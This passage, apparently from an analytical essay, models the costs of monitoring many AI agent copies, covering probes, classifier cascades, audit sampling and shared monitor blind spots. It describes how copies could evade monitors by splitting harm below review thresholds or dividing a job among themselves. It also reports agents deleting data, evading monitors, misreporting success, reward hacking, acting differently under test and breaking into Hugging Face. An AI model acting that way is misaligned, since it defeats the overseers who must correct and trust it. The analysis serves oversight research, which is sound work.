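A monitor that reviews a transcript after the run has ended reads each token once, but by then any harm has been done. To stop a harmful action, the monitor has to judge each step before it takes effect, and it often needs the context of earlier steps to do so. For example, deleting a folder may be fine if the user asked for it forty steps earlier.

The simplest solution is to give the monitor the whole transcript so far at every step, which gets expensive quickly. Suppose a run has 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each. One reading covers 200,000 tokens. A monitor that starts again from the beginning at every step reads 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, for a total of

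2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

If a monitor re-reads the whole run so far after each of n equal steps, it reads (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as it would by reading the run once. At the prices in the example, the 100-step run costs $2, so how the monitor reads determines whether monitoring is cheap or prohibitively expensive.

| How the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost | Share of the cost of the run |
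|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 200,000 | $0.20 | 10% |
| From the beginning, every ten steps | 1.1 million | $1.10 | 55% |
| From the beginning, at every step | 10.1 million | $10.10 | 505% |
| The same, with earlier text cached | 10.1 million | $1.19 | 60% |

With a monitor priced at a tenth of the model's rate, re-reading at every step costs more than the run itself once the run is longer than 19 steps. Doubling the number of copies doubles the monitoring cost, but doubling the number of steps almost quadruples it. Longer runs therefore raise the overseer's costs faster than additional copies do. The table slightly overstates the relative cost of monitoring, because agents also re-read their context at each step and the $2 excludes that cost.

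Caching means storing the results of processing earlier text, so that the monitor processes only the new part in full. The last row assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. But caching takes up memory, and a monitor watching thousands of copies needs a separate cache for each. Reading every ten steps is a simpler way to avoid much of the re-reading, but a copy can take up to nine more steps before the monitor catches up.

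Another option is a monitor that keeps a running score. Sharma and colleagues trained one to estimate, after each new token of a response, how likely the full response is to be harmful. If the estimate goes above a set limit, the system cuts the response off. The monitor saves its intermediate results, so it can update the estimate without reprocessing earlier tokens. Its output is only a number, so a reviewer still has to find out what went wrong.

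### Detectors that reuse the model's own computation

Smaller monitors cost less per token. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared classifiers of several sizes. These models sort their input into categories, here harmful and harmless, and all were trained to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. Four of them cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the model they would protect. The larger ones were generally more accurate.

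The paper also tested detectors that do not need a separate model. When a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is harmful. The copy already computes the activations to do its own work, so monitoring it adds only the multiplication and addition.

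The better of the cheap probes did about as well as the 2% classifier and cost around 0.1%. A classifier made by retraining only the last layer of the protected model, and sharing the rest, did slightly better than the 25% classifier and cost about 4%. Both costs are illustrative, because Anthropic does not publish the design of its models.

Anyone can check how much computation a probe saves when a model's design is public. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemma 3 27B, which it describes as having 46 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. An overseer can therefore run a probe on every token of every copy with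 very little extra computation. The overseer does need access to the model's activations, which a company has for models it runs itself but an outside customer usually does not.

Probes are less reliable on long inputs, such as agent transcripts. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a lot of harmless text. When Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs of up to about a million tokens, a probe of this kind missed 99% of them. A probe that used the score of the highest-scoring short stretch missed 3%, and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long inputs.

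The better design required more development work, which is part of B in the cost model. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best version. They also had an automated system try about 2,500 designs. Training a probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so they looked for designs that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

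### What Anthropic and Google measured

The best-documented overheads come from systems that look for misuse, meaning users' attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Sharma and colleagues protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the user's input and one for the model's response. Using a random sample of real queries and estimated costs per token, they calculated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This figure assumes efficient caching and covers only computing, not development or human review, so it corresponds to s/r in the cost model.

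The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The early version that the outside testers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

Anthropic's next system was more expensive at first. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single one that judged each response together with the request that led to it. This was more accurate but cost 50% more. They then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If screening an exchange costs c₁, the expensive classifier costs c₂, and the screen passes on a fraction e of the traffic, the average cost is

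c₁ + e·c₂.

In the first cascade, the screening model cost about a third as much as the expensive classifier and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The screening model accounted for about 77% of that, so the researchers replaced it with a probe that costs almost nothing. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which cut the average cost about eightfold, to about 0.055. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same factor for the actual systems.

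The finished system needed 3.5% as much computing as the original pair of classifiers. If that pair added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same monitor would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller, cheaper model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system was built to protect.

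During a month of trials on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Only part of that drop came from the new design. In the 2026 paper's side-by-side comparison, its version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement on this measure was about a third. The reduction in computing is much larger.

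Google's system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks also screens every input with a probe, but this probe can classify low-scoring inputs as harmless and high-scoring ones as harmful by itself. Only inputs with scores in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger and more expensive model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on 8% of inputs gave fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. They put the cost of such a cascade at about a fiftieth of using Flash on everything. If all inputs were equally long, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on everything, so the lower figure probably reflects shorter inputs or a different setting.

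The false alarm rate depended heavily on what users were doing. On ordinary coding requests, Flash raised false alarms 0.3% of the time and the main probe 0.7%. On harmless questions about computer security, such as how a famous data breach happened, the rates were 14% and 7%. If a person spent an hour, at $50, reviewing each of Flash's false alarms, the 14% rate would cost a security firm about $7 per run. For runs that cost $20, review alone would add 35%. When choosing the probe's settings, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

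The study covered only inputs, so it does not show whether a probe could detect partway through a run that an agent had started to misbehave.

### Watching agents for misconduct

Misuse is easier to define than misconduct by an agent. Anthropic could write rules allowing explanations of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted ones, and then have a model generate thousands of training examples from those rules. No comparable list covers everything an agent should not do. Whether it may change a test, copy a file or use a password depends on its instructions and on what it has learned during the task.

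OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives an example of the difficulty. The company tested whether a monitor could detect scheming from the model's reasoning, and compared its verdicts with those of an automated grader. The monitor often flagged behaviour as generally suspicious when the grader did not count it as the specific failure under test. In other cases the model attempted something wrong and then admitted it, which the grader counted as misconduct and the monitor did not. OpenAI concluded that much of the apparent drop in performance came from these different definitions, and decided to leave the test out of future reports until it had fixed the problem. If a monitor and a grader use different definitions of misconduct, people have to settle more of the cases, which raises f·h.

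Long runs also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so a rate that is negligible for a chatbot can be expensive for agents. Anthropic's rate of 0.05% is per query. If each of the 100 steps in an agent's run independently had that chance of being flagged, 4.9% of runs would have at least one flag. An hour of human review for each flagged run would average $2.44 per run across all runs, more than the $2 that a 100-step run costs. The steps of a real run are not independent, so a few unusual runs would probably account for many of the flags.

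An overseer can keep the cost down by adding more automated layers before a person gets involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for agents in which probes run on every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing at each stage. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

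OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the runs it monitors, with large differences between types of work. That is about 20 times the overhead of Anthropic's misuse system, but it would have to rise more than fivefold for monitoring to cost more than running the agents. This is the most relevant figure available for the MIRV comparison because it covers agents with tools, but it is one company's estimate, mainly for training and testing. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to customers' use of its Astra model with tools and reports a "significant compute cost", without giving a percentage.

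Monitoring has costs besides computing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm can therefore take up reviewers' time and halt the agents' work. OpenAI also stopped one type of training for two weeks in 2026, partly to extend its monitoring to more runs. That delay would fall under B in the cost model.

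Serious alerts can be rare in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of runs by the company's own coding agents over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. This is at most one alert per 10,000 runs, a hundredth of the rate in the worked example. Reviewing these alerts at $50 each would add no more than half a cent to the average cost of a run.

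A thorough investigation costs far more than $50. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to analyse about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had used. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the computing cost roughly $400,000. That is about $300 per transcript, or somewhat less without the message board analysis. METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on its text processing from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

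Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long. Leech and colleagues estimated that mathematical runs of similar length cost $100 to $1,000, so investigating a run this closely may cost about as much as running it. An overseer who did this for every copy would be in the position the MIRV argument describes. But if only one run in 10,000 gets a $300 investigation, the average cost of investigation is three cents per run.

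So the overhead depends on how many runs the cheap layers pass on, and false alarms can make that number large. In a study summarised in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. But they raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a person reviewed every flag at $50, each real catch would cost $125, including $75 spent on false alarms. The cost per catch would be higher where cheating is rarer.

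Probes may be able to detect some misconduct directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect a clear signal of reward hacking in a model's activations while the agent is working. Goodfire sells tools for examining how models work internally, so it has a commercial interest in this result. If the method works as well on other kinds of misconduct, it could bring the overhead of monitoring agents closer to the 1% that Anthropic reports for misuse.

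However, a cheap first layer limits what the rest of the system can catch. *Exstill* (2026) points out that the strong classifier in a cascade receives only the traffic that the screen flags. If a probe passes a harmful run as harmless, the run never reaches a later layer, so spending more on investigators does not help. OpenAI evaluates its monitors partly by auditing current internal traffic. An audit can find what the probes miss only if it includes runs they did not flag, and the overseer has to pay the full price of reading those runs.

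## Must every copy be watched if all are the same model?

Reading a run that no monitor has flagged can still be worth the money, because every copy has the same weights. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that everything works, the overseer learns that other copies may do the same, and can retrain the model or write a rule that covers all of them. A missile defender's only job is to stop warheads, and destroying one does nothing to stop the others. An overseer has to stop each harmful act and also discover whether the model tends to misbehave.

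### How many runs does discovery take?

Suppose that a share q of all runs go wrong, and the overseer reads s runs chosen at random. Each of them is fine with probability 1 − q, so the chance that the sample contains at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − q)^s.

For a 95% chance, s must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is about 3/q when q is small. The table gives costs at $2 per audit, the cost of one automated reading in the earlier example, and at $300 per audit, roughly what METR's investigation cost per transcript.

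| Share of runs that go wrong | Audits needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $300 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $118 | $17,700 |
| 2% | 149 | $298 | $44,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $6,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $60,000 | $9 million |

The formula does not include the number of copies, so a random sample of 59 runs is as informative about a million copies as about a thousand. Similarly, an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. In the earlier example, a million copies cost $20 million to run, so 30,000 automated readings would add 0.3% to that cost.

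The saving shrinks as bad runs get rarer. A thousand copies that each finish one run a day produce 30,000 runs in a month, and the overseer has to read all of them. If exactly one of a million runs is bad, the overseer has to read 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of reading the bad one, which is almost the same as watching everything.

Real rates of misbehaviour vary a great deal. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. An overseer would need only 149 sessions to find either one. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5's completions inside the company and caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately,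 in fewer than 0.01% of them. Finding a case at that rate takes at least 30,000 completions. But a completion is a single response, and an agent's run can contain hundreds. With 100 completions per run, misbehaviour in 0.01% of completions could affect as many as 1% of runs.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad run it reads. An auditor that recognises only half of them needs to read twice as many runs. False alarms matter too. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, 30,000 runs contain about three bad ones, and an auditor with a 1% false alarm rate would also flag about 300 good ones.

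OpenAI's researchers have tried this kind of sampling before a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user message and had the new model write the next response. Automated graders then counted the misbehaviour. Applied to GPT-5.1, the method would have revealed before release that the model had a new habit of using its browser as a calculator and behaving as if it had searched the web.

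For the later GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of this habit per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. By the formula, an auditor would need about 8,500 real conversations to find a case, or about 176,000 simulated ones. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system. Ordinary safety tests are less realistic still. An automated detector recognised at least 98.9% of runs from such tests as tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for them. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it is being tested, which is a reason to keep auditing real runs after release. Anthropic also wrote, in a post about security incidents, that reliably identifying the most worrying behaviour before release is still "challenging".

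A clean audit gives only limited reassurance. If 30,000 random runs contain nothing bad, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but that still allows up to 100 bad runs in every million. A sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. A clean result also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this.

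### Finding rare behaviour with fewer samples

Some methods can estimate a small probability without thousands of ordinary runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling. They altered a model's activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

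Suppose, for illustration, that half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate for the original is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version contains about 250 harmful ones to average over, while 500 answers from the original would probably contain none. In the experiments, this approach matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

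Another approach is to extrapolate from a sample of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when that probability was low. They tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as the sample grew, and projected the trend to much larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so they can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative.

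An overseer who wants to study the behaviour, and not just estimate how common it is, needs realistic examples, which still take a lot of compute to produce. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing them from a very small model, using answers of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing. Telling the model to misbehave took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples. Training it on genuine examples worked better, but overtook the low-compute methods only after about a million uses of the model. No method was accurate while using little compute, and agents with runs of millions of tokens would be much harder to study.

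All these methods also start with a behaviour somebody has defined, so random audits are still needed to find behaviours nobody has thought of.

### Harm before the first catch

Suppose the overseer audits each run with probability *a*. On average, 1/*a* bad runs happen up to and including the first one the overseer reads. With a 1% audit, that is 100 bad runs, 99 of them unread. The rate of misbehaviour affects only how long this takes. The hundredth bad run comes after about 2,000 runs if 5% of runs are bad, and after about a million if 1 in 10,000 are.

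Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage each bad run does. If each one costs $50 to fix, the overseer loses about $5,000 before discovering the problem, which may well be less than the cost of reading everything. If each one wipes out a customer's records, the same audit would find the problem far too late.

The audit can catch a run only after it has finished. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 199 incidents involving agents, 72 of which caused harm in real use. In 62 of those 72 there was no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes several such losses. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a file path wrong and deleted a user's home directory. An audit the next day would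 have found either mistake, but a backup would have helped the owner more.

If overseers learn from an audit what to look for, they can train a probe to detect it, which can make it cheaper to check actions before they take effect. So audits may lower the cost of monitoring every copy, but that monitoring is still necessary where a single action can cause serious damage.

### How alike are the copies?

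Auditing some copies is informative about the others only to the extent that they would all act the same way in the same circumstances. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each. The tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

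The sequences of tools the agents used had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and the inputs they gave those tools averaged 0.69. When the instructions were deliberately vague, these figures fell to 0.79 and 0.52. Copies of a model usually followed much the same plan and differed in the details. Differences in the details had little effect on success, but less consistent plans lowered the share of runs the agents got right from 90% to 61%.

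These models were fairly old by 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to the middle of that year and found that agents still often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. This happened even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where the model allowed it. Small differences in how computers round numbers can change a run. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

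Their consistency score makes the variation look larger than it is. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. A simpler count in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, a 2026 paper on automating data work, gives a more favourable picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same result in all three attempts on 93% of database tasks, compared with 78 to 79% for two other models.

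For an overseer, variation in whether a model agrees to do something harmful matters more than variation in how it books a meeting. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, decisions varied between attempts for 18 to 28% of the requests, mostly borderline ones. In a closer analysis, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were highly unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

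Twenty attempts can still miss a rare answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

So copies share a set of probabilities, and those probabilities depend on the context. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If copy i has its own chance p_i of misbehaving, the chance that at least one copy does so is

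1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N),

a formula that Jones and colleagues use for a set of different requests. A few risky contexts can account for nearly all of this total.

For example, suppose that 1% of runs involve a live database, that 1% of those go wrong, and that all other runs are fine. Then 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and a random audit needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. An overseer who knows that only database runs go wrong can audit those alone and needs 299 for the same chance, about a hundredth as many.

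The risky context may be hard to guess. *Holding Agents Accountable* also describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She thought it had summarised its own history to save space and lost her instruction to wait for approval. An audit of short runs would never find this, because the agent wouldn't need to summarise them. The type of action can also matter. *Trilemma* (2026), a paper on how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face still refused to email a real person because the message would probably be unwanted.

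Longer runs may also make failures less predictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's errors consist of bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. An overseer can find a repeated error with a small audit and fix it for every copy. With random errors, the overseer can use an audit to measure how common they are, but not to predict which copy will go wrong next. A better model can make fewer errors of both kinds even as the share that are random goes up.

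Copies that all behave the same way are easier to audit, but they can still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases in which a model approached a hard question in nearly the same way every time, and an automatic scorer marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, which leaves about 36 cases in which the model was consistently wrong. An overseer who looked only for copies that differed from the rest would have missed these.

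### Monitors that miss everything at once

A monitor's mistakes can also be random or shared. Suppose there are 1,000 bad runs and each has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor. If the misses are independent, the chance that the monitor catches every run is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If the misses are fully shared, there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a blind spot for this behaviour and misses all 1,000 runs, and a 99% chance that it catches them all.

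| | Independent misses | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number missed | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of missing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of missing more than 20 | under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of missing all 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

If one missed run is enough for a disaster, independent misses are much worse than a shared blind spot, because at least one miss is almost certain, while the shared blind spot leaves a 99% chance of none. The shared blind spot is worse when the overseer can absorb a few losses but not many. A bank can write off ten or even 20 fraudulent payments, but a thousand might ruin it. If the harm is proportional to the number of missed runs, the two cases are equally bad on average.

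If the misses are independent, a second reading cuts the average number missed from ten to 0.1 and raises the chance of missing none to about 90%. A second reading makes no difference if the blind spot is shared. So independent misses are the greater danger when one missed copy can do serious harm, as the MIRV argument assumes, but an overseer can reduce them by spending more.

The 99% in the table applies to a single kind of misbehaviour, and a model may have many. If there are 100 kinds and the monitor has an independent 1% chance of being unable to detect each, the chance that it cannot detect at least one is 63%. Copies can then keep misbehaving in that way until someone discovers it by other means, such as having a different reader audit unflagged runs.

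*Trilemma* shows how a blind spot can arise. Its agents took unauthorized actions, but their written reasoning seldom described these as deception. By the time an agent acted, it had usually convinced itself that the action wasn't deceptive. A monitor that searched the reasoning for a stated intention to deceive would have missed most of the cases, no matter how many transcripts it read.

A new version of a model can also make every copy harder to monitor at the same time. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models before release and reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). When a company switches all its copies to a model whose reasoning is harder to follow, a monitor that relies on that reasoning gets worse for all of them on the same day, much as a blocked radar makes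 every interceptor miss.

### Spending more on dangerous tasks

An overseer who can't afford to check every run thoroughly might do so only for tasks that could cause grave damage. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) proposes using much more expensive and reliable agents for a small fraction of tasks. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much as usual, the total cost rises by only about 10%. A run that normally costs $20 would then have a budget of $2,000, enough to pay a human reviewer for nearly 40 hours.

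The total cost depends heavily on the share of tasks that count as dangerous. Gooen's summary refers to "the <1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk". If the share is close to 1%, the same treatment roughly doubles the cost of the whole system.

A cascade applies more monitoring to runs that look suspicious. Gooen would apply more wherever a failure would do serious harm, so a dangerous run could get a thorough check even if a cascade's first layer would have missed it. Gooen's approach is closer than a cascade to Bracken's defence of missile silos.

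But Bracken's defender knew which silos were occupied. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top n% of tasks" was a percentage of, and the reply gave an easy case, a live database, especially one for a nuclear weapons programme. Gooen concedes that risk might be spread so widely among tasks that nobody could concentrate the spending, though he doesn't expect this.

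In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors called probes could recognise conversations in which a mistake might have serious consequences, such as those involving medical advice. The probes used about a millionth of the computing that a separate monitoring model would need. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best monitoring model caught 55%.

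Suppose an overseer uses that probe to choose which of a million runs get the hundredfold treatment, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The probe picks out 430 of the dangerous runs and about 10,000 harmless ones. Treating all of these costs about as much as running the million copies, so the overhead is about 100% instead of 10%. The other 570 dangerous runs get no extra protection. Real traffic might be even harder to classify, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from their test data.

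They suggest using the probe as the first layer of a cascade. Accepting more false alarms would catch more dangerous runs, but at a 20% false alarm rate the second model would have to examine about 200,000 harmless runs. That is affordable at $2 a run ($400,000 in total), but not at $2,000 a run.

An overseer may find it easier to choose which copies to watch closely by what they can do than by what their tasks appear to be. Gooen compares this to a company that gives only a few trusted employees direct access to its bank account and makes everyone else submit a request. An overseer who controls the permissions knows which copies can change a live database and needs no probe to find them. The other copies can run under ordinary monitoring, as long as they really lack that access.

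However, agents do not always stay within their tasks. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 27 involved an agent that went beyond its assigned scope, and 25 involved an agent that acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong file path or recipient. A task labeled harmless at the start could therefore become dangerous later without its label changing.

The overseer can also require approval for each dangerous action. *Holding Agents Accountable* examines a rule under which a company lists its destructive tools and records whether anyone authorised each use. If an agent deletes emails with a listed tool, the record identifies every unapproved deletion. If it uses a general command line instead, the record shows only that it ran an unapproved command, not which emails it deleted. Coding agents use the command line constantly, so requiring approval for every command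 would subject a large share of their work to expensive checks. If 10% of all runs needed checks that each cost a hundred times as much as the run itself, the checks would cost about ten times as much as running all the copies.

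## What if the copies act together?

Requiring approval for each dangerous action does not help if no single action looks dangerous. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents handling refunds, and a manager reviews every refund above $100. If each agent sends one improper refund of $90, the company loses $90,000 and the manager reviews none of them. Each transcript contains at most one small mistake, so a monitor that reads the transcripts separately has little reason to flag any of them.

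Unlike warheads, which each do their damage alone, copies of a model can share discoveries and split up a job. An overseer might therefore be able to afford a monitor for every copy and still miss the harm the copies do together.

### Harm divided among copies

If a monitor ignores any loss smaller than t, N copies can together cause a loss of almost N × t without being flagged. To keep the total below T, an overseer has to lower the limit to T/N. With 1,000 agents and a tolerance of $1,000, the limit falls to $1, and the manager has to review almost every refund.

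Copies can also divide a harmful job into steps. One copy finds a password in a public document, another checks that it works, a third duplicates a file and a fourth moves the file elsewhere. Finding the password could be an accident, and moving a file is routine. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

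### Comparing every pair

An overseer could look for connections by comparing every transcript with every other. Each of N transcripts has N − 1 possible partners, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of comparisons is

N(N − 1)/2.

A group of 1,000 copies has 499,500 pairs. In the earlier cost example, a run cost $20 and reading its transcript cost $2, so reading both transcripts in a pair costs $4. The last column of the table shows a cheaper method, in which the monitor reads each transcript once, writes a 2,000-token summary and compares only the summaries.

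| Copies | Pairs | Running the copies | Comparing full transcripts | Comparing summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | $2,000 | $19,800 | $220 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | $20,000 | $2 million | $4,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | $200,000 | $200 million | $220,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | $2 million | $20 billion | $20.2 million |

Comparing full transcripts costs more than running the copies once there are more than 11 copies. Using summaries makes each comparison a thousand times cheaper, so comparing 1,000 copies costs less than running them. But the cost of comparison still grows with the square of the number of copies, and it exceeds the cost of running them at about 9,000. A summary may also leave out the detail that connects two runs, such as an account number that seemed unimportant when the monitor read it.

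Even comparing every pair may not be enough. In the password example, no two transcripts show the whole theft. A thousand copies can form 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four, and no overseer could check them all.

### Indexes, groups and channels

An index avoids most of these comparisons. As the monitor reads each transcript, it notes the accounts, files, computers and outside companies the copy dealt with, and a program then lists which copies dealt with each. If the improper refunds all went to the same few bank accounts, the index would show that immediately. At 50 items per transcript, 1,000 copies produce 50,000 entries and 10,000 copies produce 500,000, and a computer can sort either list in seconds. The monitor still reads each transcript only once, so the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

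The index connects two runs only when they share an item, so it would miss the fraud if every refund went to a different account. It also helps little with a resource that all the copies have good reason to use, because that entry would list every copy.

The overseer can also use the index to sort copies into groups and compare only those in the same group. With g copies in each group, N copies require N(g − 1)/2 comparisons. In groups of ten, 1,000 copies need 4,500 comparisons and 10,000 copies need 45,000, so the work grows linearly as long as the groups stay the same size. But some groups may be much larger. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a group of 700 has 244,650 pairs. An overseer would not need to compare those pairs, because hundreds of agents with separate tasks have no obvious reason to be dealing with the same outside company, and a program can flag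 this by counting the agents dealing with each company.

Grouping also makes weak evidence more useful. Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score, the scores of innocent runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 100 copies working together score 3 points higher on average. A 3-point difference is too small to distinguish from random variation in a single run. But the average over 100 runs has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 point, so it would rise by at least 3 points by chance only about once in 740 times.

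This works only if the overseer groups the right copies together. If the same 100 copies are mixed in with 900 uninvolved ones, the average rises by 0.3 points, which is about the size of the random variation in a group of 1,000. A team that uses 14 accounts will look like 14 small teams to an overseer who groups by account. Grouping by target has the same weakness if the team spreads its work over several targets.

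Copies that divide up a job usually have to tell one another what they have found, so the overseer can monitor their messages. If each copy posts a similar number of messages to a shared board, the amount to read grows in proportion to the number of copies. If every copy writes separately to every other, the amount grows with the square of that number, but the cost of writing the messages grows at the same rate, so the overseer does not fall behind.

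The overseer has to know a channel exists to watch it. Copies with the same weights may also make matching choices without communicating, in which case there are no messages to read.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of copies acting together began as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

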